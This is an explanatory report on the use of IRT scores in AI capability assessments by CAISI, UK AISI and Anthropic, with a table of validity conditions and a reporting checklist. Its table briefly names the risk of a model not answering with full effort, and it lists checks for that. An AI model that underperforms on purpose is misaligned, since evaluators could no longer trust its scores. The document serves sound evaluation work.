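Government institutes and at least one developer use IRT scores in published capability assessments. None of the assessments described here used an adaptive test or certified a system by comparing its ability estimate with a cut score. They also don't show what OpenAI and Google do.

CAISI fits a Rasch model to right and wrong answers on fixed sets of benchmarks. It used results from 35 models in each of two assessments, with 16 benchmarks for DeepSeek and 15 for GLM-5.2. It rescales the abilities so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, and uses them to report how far one model is behind another. For example, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times DeepSeek's odds of solving any given task.

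The joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI warned that Kimi K3's cyber score has a wider confidence interval than other models' scores because it comes only from ExploitBench. A wider interval is correct for a short test, but it can't show how Kimi K3 would have done on the kinds of cyber task that ExploitBench leaves out.

Anthropic comes closest to using an IRT score in a formal capability decision. Its safety policy sets a threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons probably related to automation. Anthropic tracks this acceleration partly with its own IRT-based version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

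Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98, with a 95% interval from 158.20 to 169.00. Anthropic compared this with the trend for earlier models and saw no sign of further acceleration. It concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, mainly because its staff's daily experience was that Mythos 5.1 was not close to replacing them. The index was one piece of evidence about a trend, and no particular score would have determined whether the model had crossed the threshold.

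The interval also leaves out some uncertainty. Anthropic refits the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. If the index behaves like an average over benchmarks, the resulting intervals are about half as wide as they should be to account for how much the score would vary across similar sets of benchmarks. When it introduced the index with Mythos Preview, Anthropic named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty and said that too few were hard enough for that model. Anthropic's estimate of how much faster progress had become ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 times, depending on where it split the trend.

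Anthropic's reliance on daily use reflects a limit of the test items. Anthropic had difficulty showing the basis for its judgment because Mythos Preview did so well on tasks clear enough to serve as formal tests. METR tested Mythos 5.1 before release and found it below expert level on two evaluations that require judgment and open-ended reasoning. A bank of tasks that are easy to score could therefore overstate how close a model is to replacing researchers.

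NIST, the US standards agency to which CAISI belongs, has begun other work that could support certificates. In a NIST report, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend statistical models that estimate item difficulty and separate the sources of variation in benchmark results. In July 2026, NIST (2026) announced a voluntary programme that tests models on blind data in a closed environment, which reduces the risk of exposure. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, whose senior authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, recommend that developers and evaluators adopt IRT, but this is a research recommendation and not official policy.

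### What must hold

Errors in the table that make the score too high can invalidate a certificate of competence, while those that make it too low can invalidate a clearance.

| What must hold | How the score errs if it doesn't | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Item parameters hold for the new system | Either way | Compare predicted and actual pass rates for recent systems, by topic |
| The bank has enough items around the cut score | Too uncertain to decide, or too dependent on the prior | Count unused items within one logit of the cut score |
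| The system hasn't seen the items | Too high | Compare results on fresh items of known difficulty |
| The system answers with full effort | Too low | Add easy check items, score refusals both ways, and vary prompts and incentives |
| The setup brings out the capability | Too low | Try several scaffolds and larger budgets until the score stops rising |
| The marking is right | Too high if lenient, too low if answer keys are wrong | Have experts check a sample of passes and failures |
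| The items cover the capability in the right proportions | Either way | Set quotas by topic and report separate scores |
| The score predicts behaviour in use | Either way | Compare it with results on realistic tasks outside the bank |

Evaluators can check some of the conditions more fully than others. They can count the items near a cut score exactly, but they can never prove that a setup brought out everything a system can do. A clearance therefore always depends on how hard the evaluators tried to draw out the system's capabilities.

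### What to report

CAISI's draft guidance on benchmarks asks evaluators to state what capability they are measuring and how they intend to use the results, according to Executive Gov. For an adaptive certificate, this means naming the cut score, the direction of the claim and the accepted error rate before the test. The certificate should then report:

- The exact version of the system and its settings, including prompt, tools, effort level, token budget and safeguards. CAISI gives most of these for GLM-5.2, down to the number format of the weights, and reproduced two of the developer's own results to check its setup. The tested version should also match the deployed one. Anthropic used a variant without safeguards for its biological red-teaming of Mythos 5.1, and suspects that this variant had somewhat more pronounced weaknesses.
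- The item bank, with its content quotas and the number of items near the cut score.
- The calibration sample: how many models, from which developers and dates, and how well the item parameters have predicted later systems.
- The exposure history of the items. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* proposes shared records of item use and contamination, which would make this easier to check.
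- Refusals, empty replies and answers from fallback models, with the estimate under each way of scoring them.
- The ability estimate, its standard error, any allowance for bias, and the reason the test stopped. A test that ended because the interval cleared the cut score supports a stronger claim than one that ran out of items.
- Every earlier attempt by the same system or its close variants.
- An expiry date, and the events that would end the certificate sooner.

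A certificate of competence should lapse when the developer changes the model or the service that runs it. A clearance can lapse even if the model doesn't change, because a better scaffold may bring out abilities that didn't appear in the original test. If the model's weights are public, the evaluator can withdraw the clearance, but nobody can recall the copies already downloaded.
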